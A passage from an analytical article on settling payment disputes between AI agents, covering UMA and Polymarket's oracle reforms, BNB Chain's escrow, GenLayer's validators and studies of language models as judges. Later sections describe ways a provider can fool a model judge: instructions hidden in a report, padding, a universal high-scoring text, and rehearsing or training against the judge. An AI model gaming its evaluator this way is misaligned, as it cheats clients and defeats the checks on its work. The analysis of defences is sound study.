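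The actual results were close to this. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that wrong proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month of enforcement. By November 2025 the list had grown to 177 addresses. To qualify now, a proposer must have made at least five proposals in six months and been right more than 95% of the time, according to UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist*. Polymarket's instructions still say anyone can propose, although most of its markets now use the list.

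The reform was a sensible way to reduce careless errors, but it did nothing about ambiguous questions or the concentration of votes, and voters can still bet on the questions they decide. The number of contracts going to a vote nearly tripled in the six months to April 2026. Growth in betting may account for much of that increase, so the increase doesn't show that the reform failed.

A further change would give UMA and Polymarket staff more control. In July 2026, the security company OpenZeppelin (2026) reviewed a contract that connects UMA to a new version of Polymarket. UMA's staff would choose the bond and challenge window for each question, within limits. A trusted party would have to finalise each answer, and the contract would set no deadline.

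The review also mentions that Polymarket's administrator or an arbitrator can set a result directly, although The Defiant had reported in June that Polymarket could not override a vote. The power to set results could correct one like the result on the minerals deal, but bettors would have to trust the company to use it fairly. Kalshi, a rival site that US regulators oversee, already settles disputes itself.

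### BNB Chain's escrow

BNB Chain's *BNBAgent SDK* (2026), published on 17 March, introduced a toolkit for building agents that hire each other under ERC-8183. The toolkit ran on a test network, and UMA's token holders were to decide disputes. When it moved to the main network on 18 May, BNB Chain (2026) no longer mentioned UMA. BNB Chain's current documentation, also titled *BNBAgent SDK*, describes a "UMA-style" system in which a group of approved voters hears disputes.

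The switch therefore came after 17 March. The May announcement suggests it had happened by then but doesn't specify who would settle disputes. BNB Chain gives no reason for the change.

The escrow consists of three contracts. AgenticCommerce holds the money and keeps track of each job's state, following ERC-8183. OptimisticPolicy contains the rule for deciding whether the provider gets paid. EvaluatorRouter connects the two, and the client names it as the job's evaluator. Developers could write other policies, but OptimisticPolicy is the only one in the first version. The 100 USDC job would go like this, if the escrow accepted USDC:

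1. The client and provider agree on the price, terms and deliverables in private messages. The agreed description goes on the blockchain.
2. The client creates the job, links it to OptimisticPolicy and locks the money.
3. The provider stores the dataset and report elsewhere and submits a hash. This starts the challenge window.
4. If the client doesn't dispute the work before the window closes, anyone can ask EvaluatorRouter to settle the job. The provider receives the payment, less a platform fee.
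5. If the client does dispute it, the approved voters can vote to reject the work. Enough votes give the client a refund.
6. If the job expires without a verdict, the client can claim its money back.

The fourth step lets an honest provider settle the job itself once the window has closed, so it doesn't have to depend on an evaluator who may never respond. The provider must deliver early enough for the window to close before the job expires, and it shouldn't rely on anyone else to request settlement.

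The rule makes the client responsible for disputing bad work before the deadline. If the client's agent crashes, runs out of money for transaction fees or misses the deadline for some other reason, the provider can collect 100 USDC for an empty file. A dishonest provider could make a missed deadline more likely by submitting many jobs at once or attacking the client's server. In the earlier example, honest work cost 80 USDC and junk cost nothing. Even if the escrow never refused good work, the client would have to dispute at least 80% of junk deliverables in time for honest work to be at least as profitable as junk.

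This may be easier for agents than for people because an agent can watch for deliveries day and night, but it still has to recognise bad work. A client's agent that only compared the dataset with its schema would miss invented rows, and the escrow would release the payment because the agent hadn't objected.

An attentive client seems to have too much power. The documentation describes a vote to reject but no vote to approve. In its diagram of a job's life cycle, a disputed job ends either when enough voters reject it or when it expires without enough votes, and the client gets its money back in both cases.

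| After the provider submits | ERC-8183 with a separate evaluator | BNB Chain's escrow |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody responds | The client can claim a refund after expiry | The provider can collect once the window closes |
| The client objects | The evaluator still decides | Voters can reject the work |
| The client objects and the judges do nothing | The client can claim a refund after expiry | The client can claim a refund after expiry |
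| The judges think the work is good | The evaluator can approve it | The diagram shows no way to approve it |

If the contracts follow the diagram, a client could read the finished report, dispute it and always get a refund. But BNB Chain also writes in its documentation that votes "flip the verdict" to a rejection, which could mean that approval stands unless enough voters object, an outcome the diagram doesn't show. The documentation doesn't mention a bond for clients who raise disputes, so a false dispute may cost them almost nothing.

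UMA avoids this problem because its voters can choose either side, and a disputer who is wrong loses the bond. BNB Chain could add both features. Until it does, a provider would be wise to show the client only a sample of the work before the challenge window closes, although this would make it harder for an honest client to judge whether to object.

The approved voters have advantages over UMA's token holders. There are probably fewer of them, so the client could share its sales records with them without publishing the data to everyone who owns a token. A voter who behaves badly can also be removed. But a small group is easier to bribe, and the documentation doesn't mention any stake members could lose, any fee for reading a report, or who chooses the members. If BNB Chain does, the client and provider have to trust its choices.

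### From public bets to private jobs

Some of Polymarket's problems would matter less to an escrow for small jobs, because nobody would buy millions of tokens to win a dispute over 100 USDC. The danger would be greater if the same small group of voters decided hundreds of one provider's disputes, since a single bribe could then affect all of them.

Polymarket's low dispute rate is also a poor guide to how often disputes would arise in BNB Chain's escrow. Thousands of people can check whether a team won a match, and those who bet correctly lose money if a false answer stands. In BNB Chain's escrow, only the client can dispute a deliverable, and perhaps only the client will have seen it. The client could fail to notice bad work, or could falsely dispute good work if every dispute led to a refund.

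Bonds of Polymarket's size would deter many honest clients from raising disputes. Suppose a client disputes a 100 USDC job under UMA's rules, with a bond of 750 USDC. If it wins, it recovers the 100 USDC and receives 375 USDC from the provider's bond. If it loses, it forfeits its own bond. The dispute is worth raising only if the client has more than a 61% chance of winning. With a bond of 20 USDC, a 16% chance would be enough, but a client could then risk disputing a good report in the hope that the voters would make a mistake.

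UMA also expects voters to work from public evidence. A company's sales table is private, and publishing it to settle a dispute could cost the client more than the job is worth. Every token holder who has staked must vote or pay a penalty, even on a question that interests only the client and provider. If 100 holders each spent ten minutes on the two-page report, they would spend almost 17 hours in total on a dispute over 100 USDC, whereas Kleros would need only three jurors to read it.

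The same arguments over wording would arise in agent escrow. Polymarket writes its questions for thousands of readers and publishes detailed rules for each, yet people still disagreed about what "suit" and "live" meant. An instruction to write two pages on "what the data show" is vaguer than either word.

A client and provider have an advantage over Polymarket because they can agree on clearer terms before any work starts. Polymarket can't change a question without hurting some of the people who have already bet on it. The two parties could agree that the provider must explain every monthly change in sales of more than 10% in the report, and check for missing orders before attributing a change to demand. Voters could then check the report against these requirements, and the client's own agent could use them to decide whether to stay silent.

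## Language models as judges of whether work meets the contract

Specific terms, such as a requirement to explain every monthly sales change of more than 10%, would help a language model as much as they would help human voters. A model can read a two-page report in seconds, usually for a few cents. Developers are therefore building systems in which a model's verdict releases the payment, on every job or only when the client and provider disagree.

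Under ERC-8183, which accepts any address as the evaluator, a model could judge the report like this:

1. Before the work starts, the client and provider agree on a model, a pass mark and a rubric, which lists the qualities to look for and describes what each score means.
2. The provider submits the report's hash and sends the report to the evaluator's program, which checks that the two match.
3. The program puts the terms, the rubric and the report into a prompt and sends it to the model.
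4. The model returns a score in an agreed format, usually with reasons.
5. The program compares the score with the pass mark and signs a transaction that approves or rejects the job. It can attach a hash of the reasons. The escrow then pays or refunds.

The escrow receives only the signed transaction. The program's operator could therefore ignore the score, switch to a cheaper model or change the prompt, unless a proof, an enclave or a committee of verifiers confirms that the agreed model gave the verdict.

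The model also needs the client's original table. It can judge from the report alone whether the writing is clear, but it can't discover that half the April orders from the largest region are missing. Ten thousand orders would make a very long prompt, so the program might let the model run calculations on the table instead. That would cost more than reading two pages once.

### GenLayer's validators

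GenLayer, a blockchain whose contracts can consult language models, has many computers make the decision instead of one. These computers, called validators, run different models and vote:

1. One validator, the leader, runs the contract with its own model and proposes a result.
2. The other validators run it with their models and submit encrypted votes.
3. The leader and then the others reveal what they did. If a majority agrees, the network provisionally accepts the result. If not, a new leader may try, or the case may end as "undetermined".
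4. During an appeal window, anyone can challenge the result. If nobody does, it becomes final.

Two models rarely write the same sentence, so each contract's developer has to define what counts as agreement. For a pass or fail, the developer can require the validators' answers to match. For a written explanation, a language model can compare the answers against criteria that the developer sets, although this adds another judgement that may be wrong. According to GenLayer, the contracts can also use images, audio transcripts and live web pages. That would suit a job such as designing a website, but the provider could change the site between one validator's visit and the next.

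GenLayer's *Appeals Process* requires a bond from anyone who appeals. New validators first decide whether to reconsider the case. If they agree to, a new leader proposes a result, and the original and new validators vote on it together. Further appeals double the number of validators until a majority agrees or every validator has taken part. A successful appellant earns a reward, and an unsuccessful one may lose its bond. An escrow that uses this system should wait for the final result, because a successful appeal can't recover money that the provider has already taken.

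Heurist's *internetcourt* (2026) describes how two agents could use GenLayer to settle a dispute on another blockchain, in this case a test network. Their agreement contains a statement, guidelines for judging it and a definition of acceptable evidence. If both sides give the same answer, the case ends at once. Otherwise they submit evidence, and GenLayer's models decide for one side or return "undetermined". The escrow needs a rule for that third result, and whichever side the rule favours will have a reason to make the evidence confusing. The GenLayer Foundation later led the launch of Internet Court as an open standard in July 2026, and The Sociable names OKX among the companies that joined.

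GenLayer cites Condorcet's jury theorem to justify its voting. Under the theorem, a majority is more reliable than any single judge. As with Kleros's jurors, this holds only if the judges do better than chance and make their mistakes independently. Running different models doesn't guarantee either.

### The plan for Arc

Circle, which issues USDC, opened its blockchain, Arc, to the public in September 2026 (Roberts, 2026, *The corporate blockchain wars are heating up as Circle's Arc goes live*). In an interview published on 17 October, Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, outlined a system for Arc in which AI jurors or arbitrators would work alongside human arbitrators to assess an agent's disputed work before a decision on payment.

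The system is still only a plan. EconoTimes' *Circle CEO Describes Arc Project to Settle AI-Agent Payment Disputes* (2026) notes that Allaire did not present it as available. On 6 November, EconoTimes' *Circle Launches Managed Payments and Expands AI Agent Marketplace* (2026) still described Arc's whole agent sector as planned.

Much will depend on how people and models divide the work. Human arbitrators who read the evidence first could catch a model's mistakes, but if they saw the model's verdict first and had little time, they might just repeat it.

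### Agreeing with UMA's voters

One way to test a model judge is to give it disputes that people have already settled. Wen and colleagues did this with 259 disputed Polymarket questions that had a final result under UMA's process. They gave five models access to web search and told them to use only information from before the ruling. Each model answered each question three times, and the researchers used its most common answer.

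| Model | Agreed with the ruling | Gave the same answer all three times |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 232 of 259 (89.6%) | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 231 of 259 (89.2%) | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 228 of 259 (88.0%) | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 203 of 259 (78.4%) | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 185 of 259 (71.4%) | 86.1% |

All five models are now more than a year old, and current ones might agree more often. But the measured agreement may also be too high, because the only safeguard against the models using later information was an instruction in the prompt. A search about a famous dispute could easily turn up a news story about how it ended. Wen and colleagues also don't compare the models with a program that always gives the most common ruling. If most disputes ended in "No", such a program would agree with most rulings without reading anything.

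Even if a model matched every vote, that would show only that it can predict votes. In the market on Ukraine's minerals deal, token holders chose "Yes" although the two countries had not reached an agreement. A test that scores models against the vote would have marked the correct answer, "No", as wrong.

Suppose 26 of the 259 rulings, about 10%, were wrong, and each question had two possible answers. DeepSeek's model disagreed with 27 rulings. If those included all 26 wrong ones, the model was right 258 times, compared with 233 for the voters. If it agreed with all 26 wrong rulings, it was right only 206 times. The agreement rate therefore can't show whether the model is better or worse than the voters. Someone would have to judge the disputes independently to find out.

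A model's consistency is also weak evidence that it is correct. The search version of GPT-4o gave the same answer three times on 86% of the questions, but it agreed with the ruling on only 71%.

Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict disputes. They showed four models the rules for 549 questions that people later disputed and 549 that nobody did. The best model was right 57% of the time and the worst 40%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers concluded that most disputes arose from later events and conflicting reports, which the rules alone couldn't reveal. Terms for commissioned work may be easier to assess, since they don't depend on the news, but a model may still miss phrases that could cause a dispute.

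### Judging 120 answers

Sun and colleagues used human scores as their standard instead of a vote with money at stake. They took 120 answers from HelpSteer2, a collection of chatbot answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The sample had 24 answers at each score. Answers scored 3 or 4 counted as good, which made 48 good answers and 72 poor ones.

Fourteen models scored each answer against the request, using a rubric that covered relevance, correctness, completeness and whether the answer met the user's requirements. They did not see the human scores. A model score of 3 or more counted as approval. The table gives the results for four Qwen models, the first three of which have 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters.

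| Judge | Poor answers approved | Good answers withheld | The two error rates added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 57 of 72 (79%) | 4 of 48 (8%) | 88% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 28 of 72 (39%) | 17 of 48 (35%) | 74% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 19 of 72 (26%) | 19 of 48 (40%) | 66% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 16 of 72 (22%) | 25 of 48 (52%) | 74% |

The last column shows how much reading the answers improved the judge's decisions. A program that approved answers at random, without reading them, would have error rates that add up to about 100%, however often it approved. The smallest Qwen model did only a little better. The larger ones approved fewer poor answers but also withheld payment for more good ones, so part of their apparent improvement in judgement came from being stricter.

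For the 100 USDC job, honest work is more profitable only if the two rates add up to less than 20%. With the 9-billion-parameter model as judge, an honest provider would lose about 20 USDC per job on average, while one who submitted poor work that cost nothing to produce would earn about 26 USDC.

These figures probably exaggerate the problem for a well-chosen judge. The three Qwen3.5 models are small, and Qwen3.6 Plus ran with its optional reasoning switched off. A third of the poor answers had a human score of 2, just below the standard, and reasonable people might have passed some of them. The answers were also spread evenly across the scores, which real deliverables would not be. But chatbot answers are shorter and easier to assess than much of the work agents sell, and none of these answers came from a provider trying to deceive the judge.

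### When the judge gives no usable verdict

GLM-5.3 failed to produce a score that the evaluator's program could read for 39 of the 120 answers, so a contract could not have acted on its judgment in those cases. In 38 of them, the model reached the limit of 1,024 tokens, which covered both its reasoning and its reply. In the other, its reply was in the wrong format.

Sun and colleagues passed all the judgements through an ERC-8183 escrow to see what would happen to the money. Fourteen single judges and two committees assessed each answer, which made 1,920 cases. The researchers ran these once with a strict parser, which accepted only a score in the exact format, and once with a more tolerant one that could find a single clear score inside a longer reply.

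| What happened | Strict reader | Tolerant reader |
|---|---|---|
| The provider was paid | 952 | 1,019 |
| The judge rejected the work | 736 | 760 |
| The job expired without a verdict, so the client got a refund | 232 | 141 |

The tolerant reader recovered a score in 91 cases. Of these, 24 were rejections, so the client got a refund either way. The other 67 were approvals, where a strict escrow would have refunded the client because of stray words around the score. Of those approvals, 27 were for good answers and 40 were for poor ones. That is the same proportion of good answers as in the whole sample, so fixing the format made the escrow pay more often without making it more selective.

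The escrow followed its instructions in every case. But because ERC-8183 refunds the client when no verdict arrives, a client who sets the rules could prevent a verdict with a tight length limit or a fussy format, and get a good deal of work without paying. Both sides should test the judge on sample work before signing. The contract should also allow another attempt, perhaps with a second model, when the first produces no score, but not just because somebody dislikes the score.

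### Why more judges may not help

Adding a second model does not necessarily correct the first one's mistakes. Sun and colleagues first paired Qwen3.5 9B with Gemma 4 E4B, a model from Google, and required both to approve. Wrong approvals fell from 19 to 17, but only because Gemma gave no usable vote on two of the poor answers, and it approved the other 17.

They then added a third model, Ministral 3 3B. When all three had to approve, wrong approvals fell from 17 to 13, but the committee withheld payment for more good answers and failed to reach a verdict more often. Under majority rule, wrong approvals doubled to 34. Two approvals were still enough to release the money, but any two of the three models could now give them, so Ministral could supply the second vote for an answer that Qwen or Gemma had refused.

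The researchers also formed every possible committee of one, three, five and seven from their eight smaller models. For each size, the median number of wrong approvals under majority rule was 44 or 45 out of 72. Single models ranged from 19 to 67, while committees of seven ranged only from 42 to 50. A large committee therefore protected the client from the worst judge, but it approved more poor answers than the best judge did alone. This is unsurprising because five of the eight models each approved more than half the poor answers.

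Condorcet's theorem fails for these models partly because many of them are wrong more often than right about poor work. It can also fail when good judges make the same mistakes. Models learn from much of the same text, and their makers often train them in similar ways, so an argument that misleads one may well mislead the others.

To measure the effect of shared mistakes, let *n* be the number of judges, *e* the chance that each is wrong, and ρ the correlation between any two judges' errors. A correlation of 0 means that any two judges err independently, and 1 means that they always err together.

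1. For one judge, the variance of the error is *e*(1 − *e*).
2. For the average of *n* independent judges, it falls to *e*(1 − *e*)/*n*.
3. If the errors are correlated, it falls only to *e*(1 − *e*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]/*n*.
4. The committee's average therefore varies as much as that of a smaller number of independent judges, which is

n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

Seven judges with an error correlation of 0.5 count as 7/(1 + 6 × 0.5) = 1.75 independent ones.

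| Judges | Count as, if ρ = 0 | Count as, if ρ = 0.2 | Count as, if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.14 | 1.50 |
| 7 | 7 | 3.18 | 1.75 |
| 15 | 15 | 3.95 | 1.88 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.81 | 1.98 |

Adding more judges never raises the effective number of independent judges above 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between judges. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 2. Appeals that keep doubling the number of validators would soon add cost without adding much new information.

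The formula describes how much the average varies, but it doesn't directly give the committee's error rate. To calculate that rate, Sun and colleagues construct an example in which all the judges share one random result with probability ρ and otherwise err independently. If each judge is wrong 20% of the time, seven independent judges reach a wrong majority about 3% of the time. With a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, they do so about 12% of the time. Even a committee of a million would be wrong 10% of the time, because in half of all cases the judges share one result, which is wrong 20% of the time.

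For an escrow, the correlation that matters is between the models' errors on bad work, including work designed to deceive. Models that usually make different mistakes could all fall for the same trick, and a provider trying to deceive them would look for such a trick. Sun and colleagues have not yet measured how much of their committees' failure came from shared mistakes and how much from poor individual judgement. To separate the two, they would have to compare the real votes with simulated independent votes that had the same approval rates.

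### Text that sways a judge

In a model's prompt, the rubric and the provider's report are both just text. A provider can exploit this by hiding instructions in the report that the model may follow as if they came from the client, or by writing in a style that tends to earn high scores.

A preference for longer answers was one of the first weaknesses researchers measured in language models used as judges. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues padded answers containing lists by repeating the same points in different words. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude each preferred the padded answers 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. In 2024 Yann Dubois and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4 to answer questions briefly or at length, and had an automated judge compare the results with the model's ordinary answers. The brief answers won 23% of the comparisons and the long ones 64%.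 A statistical correction for length narrowed the range to between 42% and 52%.

The correction did not stop deliberate attacks. Later in 2024, Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues wrote one text and submitted it as the answer to every question in the same test. The text answered none of the questions, but its win rate after the correction was 86.5%. Newer models are probably harder to fool in these ways, though attackers have improved their methods too. A provider needs only one method that works on the judge in its contract.

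Models may also favour their own writing. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that the better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

If a judge in an escrow has the same preference, a provider could improve its chances by writing the report with the judge's own model, and a careful human analyst might go unpaid. The effect could be smaller than in a direct comparison, because the judge would score one report against the terms without seeing a competing one. Choosing a judge model made by a different company than the provider's is a simple precaution, though the provider can easily lie about which model it used.

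Even an unbiased judge may lack the skill to see what is missing from a report. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index of model capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models were doing the work rather than judging it, but a model that would overlook the missing April orders in its own analysis may well overlook them in the provider's.

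### Defences and what they achieve

Sun and colleagues call a judge "persuasion-robust" if it always gives the same verdict on two messages with the same relevant facts. They suggest extracting the facts first, putting them in a standard form and giving the judge only those. This would work well for the dataset, because a program could pass on the number of rows, the totals and any mismatches with the original table, leaving the provider no room for persuasive language. It would work less well for the report, because the client is paying for the explanation, and a summary might leave out what makes that explanation good or bad.

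Another defence is to have the judge work out its own answer before it sees the provider's. When Lianmin Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to maths questions, it made mistakes in 14 of 20 cases with an ordinary prompt, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution it had produced separately. A judge could list the main findings from the client's table before reading the report, then check whether the report covered them. This would take more work than a quick reading, and it would help only if the judge noticed the missing orders itself.

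The parties could also replace one broad question with several narrow ones. Style has a lot of influence on a model's answer to "Is this a good report?" It has less influence on the answers to "Does the report explain the fall in April?" and "Did the provider check whether any region's orders were missing?", and either side can check the model's reasons for those answers against the report. But a provider can satisfy each question with a sentence and still produce a useless analysis, just as it can pass a published acceptance test with useless work.

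Making evaluators post larger bonds doesn't protect against misleading reports. Sun and colleagues compare two ways of getting a false approval, buying votes and misleading the judges, and point out that an attacker will use the cheaper one. Suppose a provider can spend 10 USDC on a misleading report that works half the time, so each success costs 20 USDC on average. Larger bonds might raise the price of bribery to 500 or 5,000 USDC, but misleading the judges would still cost 20.

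### Rehearsing before submission

The best argument for model judges is their price. In the earlier example, a Kleros jury costs 15 USDC and takes days, which is too much for a 5 USDC job. If a model charges 5 USDC per million tokens, a judgement that uses 10,000 tokens costs 0.05 USDC. At that price, a model could assess every job instead of only the disputed ones. It could also give reasons for each refusal so that the provider can correct the work.

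A language model's written reasons may not be the real cause of its score, but they can give the provider a specific error to appeal, which a vote by token holders doesn't. If the stated reason is that the report never mentions April, but the report's second paragraph is about April, the provider has a clear ground for appeal.

But a provider can use the same cheap model to rehearse. It can write a draft, run the judge on it in private, change a few sentences and try again. Suppose each draft of a poor report has an independent 26% chance of passing, which is how often Qwen3.5 9B approved poor answers. With ten drafts, the chance that at least one passes is

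1 − 0.74^10 ≈ 95%.

The ten rehearsals would cost 50 cents. Real drafts of the same report would not be independent, but a provider could read the judge's reasons and revise the draft to address them, which should work better than trying at random. A provider could go further and train a model to get the judge's approval, as Chan and colleagues did.

A more consistent judge makes rehearsal more reliable. Sun and colleagues repeated 96 judgements on models they ran themselves and got the same result every time, so a draft that passed in private would also have passed in the escrow. Models they reached through a commercial service were less consistent, and the least consistent one repeated its result in only 7 of 12 cases. Inconsistency makes rehearsal harder, but it also makes an honest provider's payment depend partly on luck.

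Rehearsal can be honest. A provider that has done the work might notice that its report lacks a required explanation and add it, which benefits both sides. Practice would improve good work but might only make bad work look better, so an average error rate from a test like the one with 120 answers understates how often both would pass once providers had practised.

The contract could pick the judge at random from a list of models after the provider submits the report, so that the provider doesn't know in advance which one to practise on. How much this helps depends on how often the models give different verdicts on bad work. In the experiment, Gemma approved every poor answer that Qwen had approved, leaving aside those on which Gemma gave no usable vote, so switching to Gemma would not have stopped a provider who had practised on Qwen. A private model would be even harder to practise on, but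 the provider could learn from its verdicts over many jobs.

People could instead review a random sample of the approvals. Suppose a Kleros-style jury checks 5% of them, which costs an average of 0.75 USDC per job, and a provider that fails the review loses its payment and a stake. If juries reach the right verdict 89.6% of the time, as in the earlier example, they would catch about 4.5% of the providers that submit junk. The stake would have to be about 2,130 USDC to make junk unprofitable. But juries would also wrongly fail about one in ten of the honest reports they reviewed, which would cost an honest provider an average of about 11 USDC per job, more than half its profit.

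Honest providers could be less likely to lose their stake if juries confiscated it only for obvious fraud, such as an invented table or instructions hidden in the text. For a weak report, the jury would just refund the client. This would deter the crudest attacks on the judge, but a provider that polished a shallow report until the model approved it would risk only its fee, and at a 5% review rate it would usually keep that.
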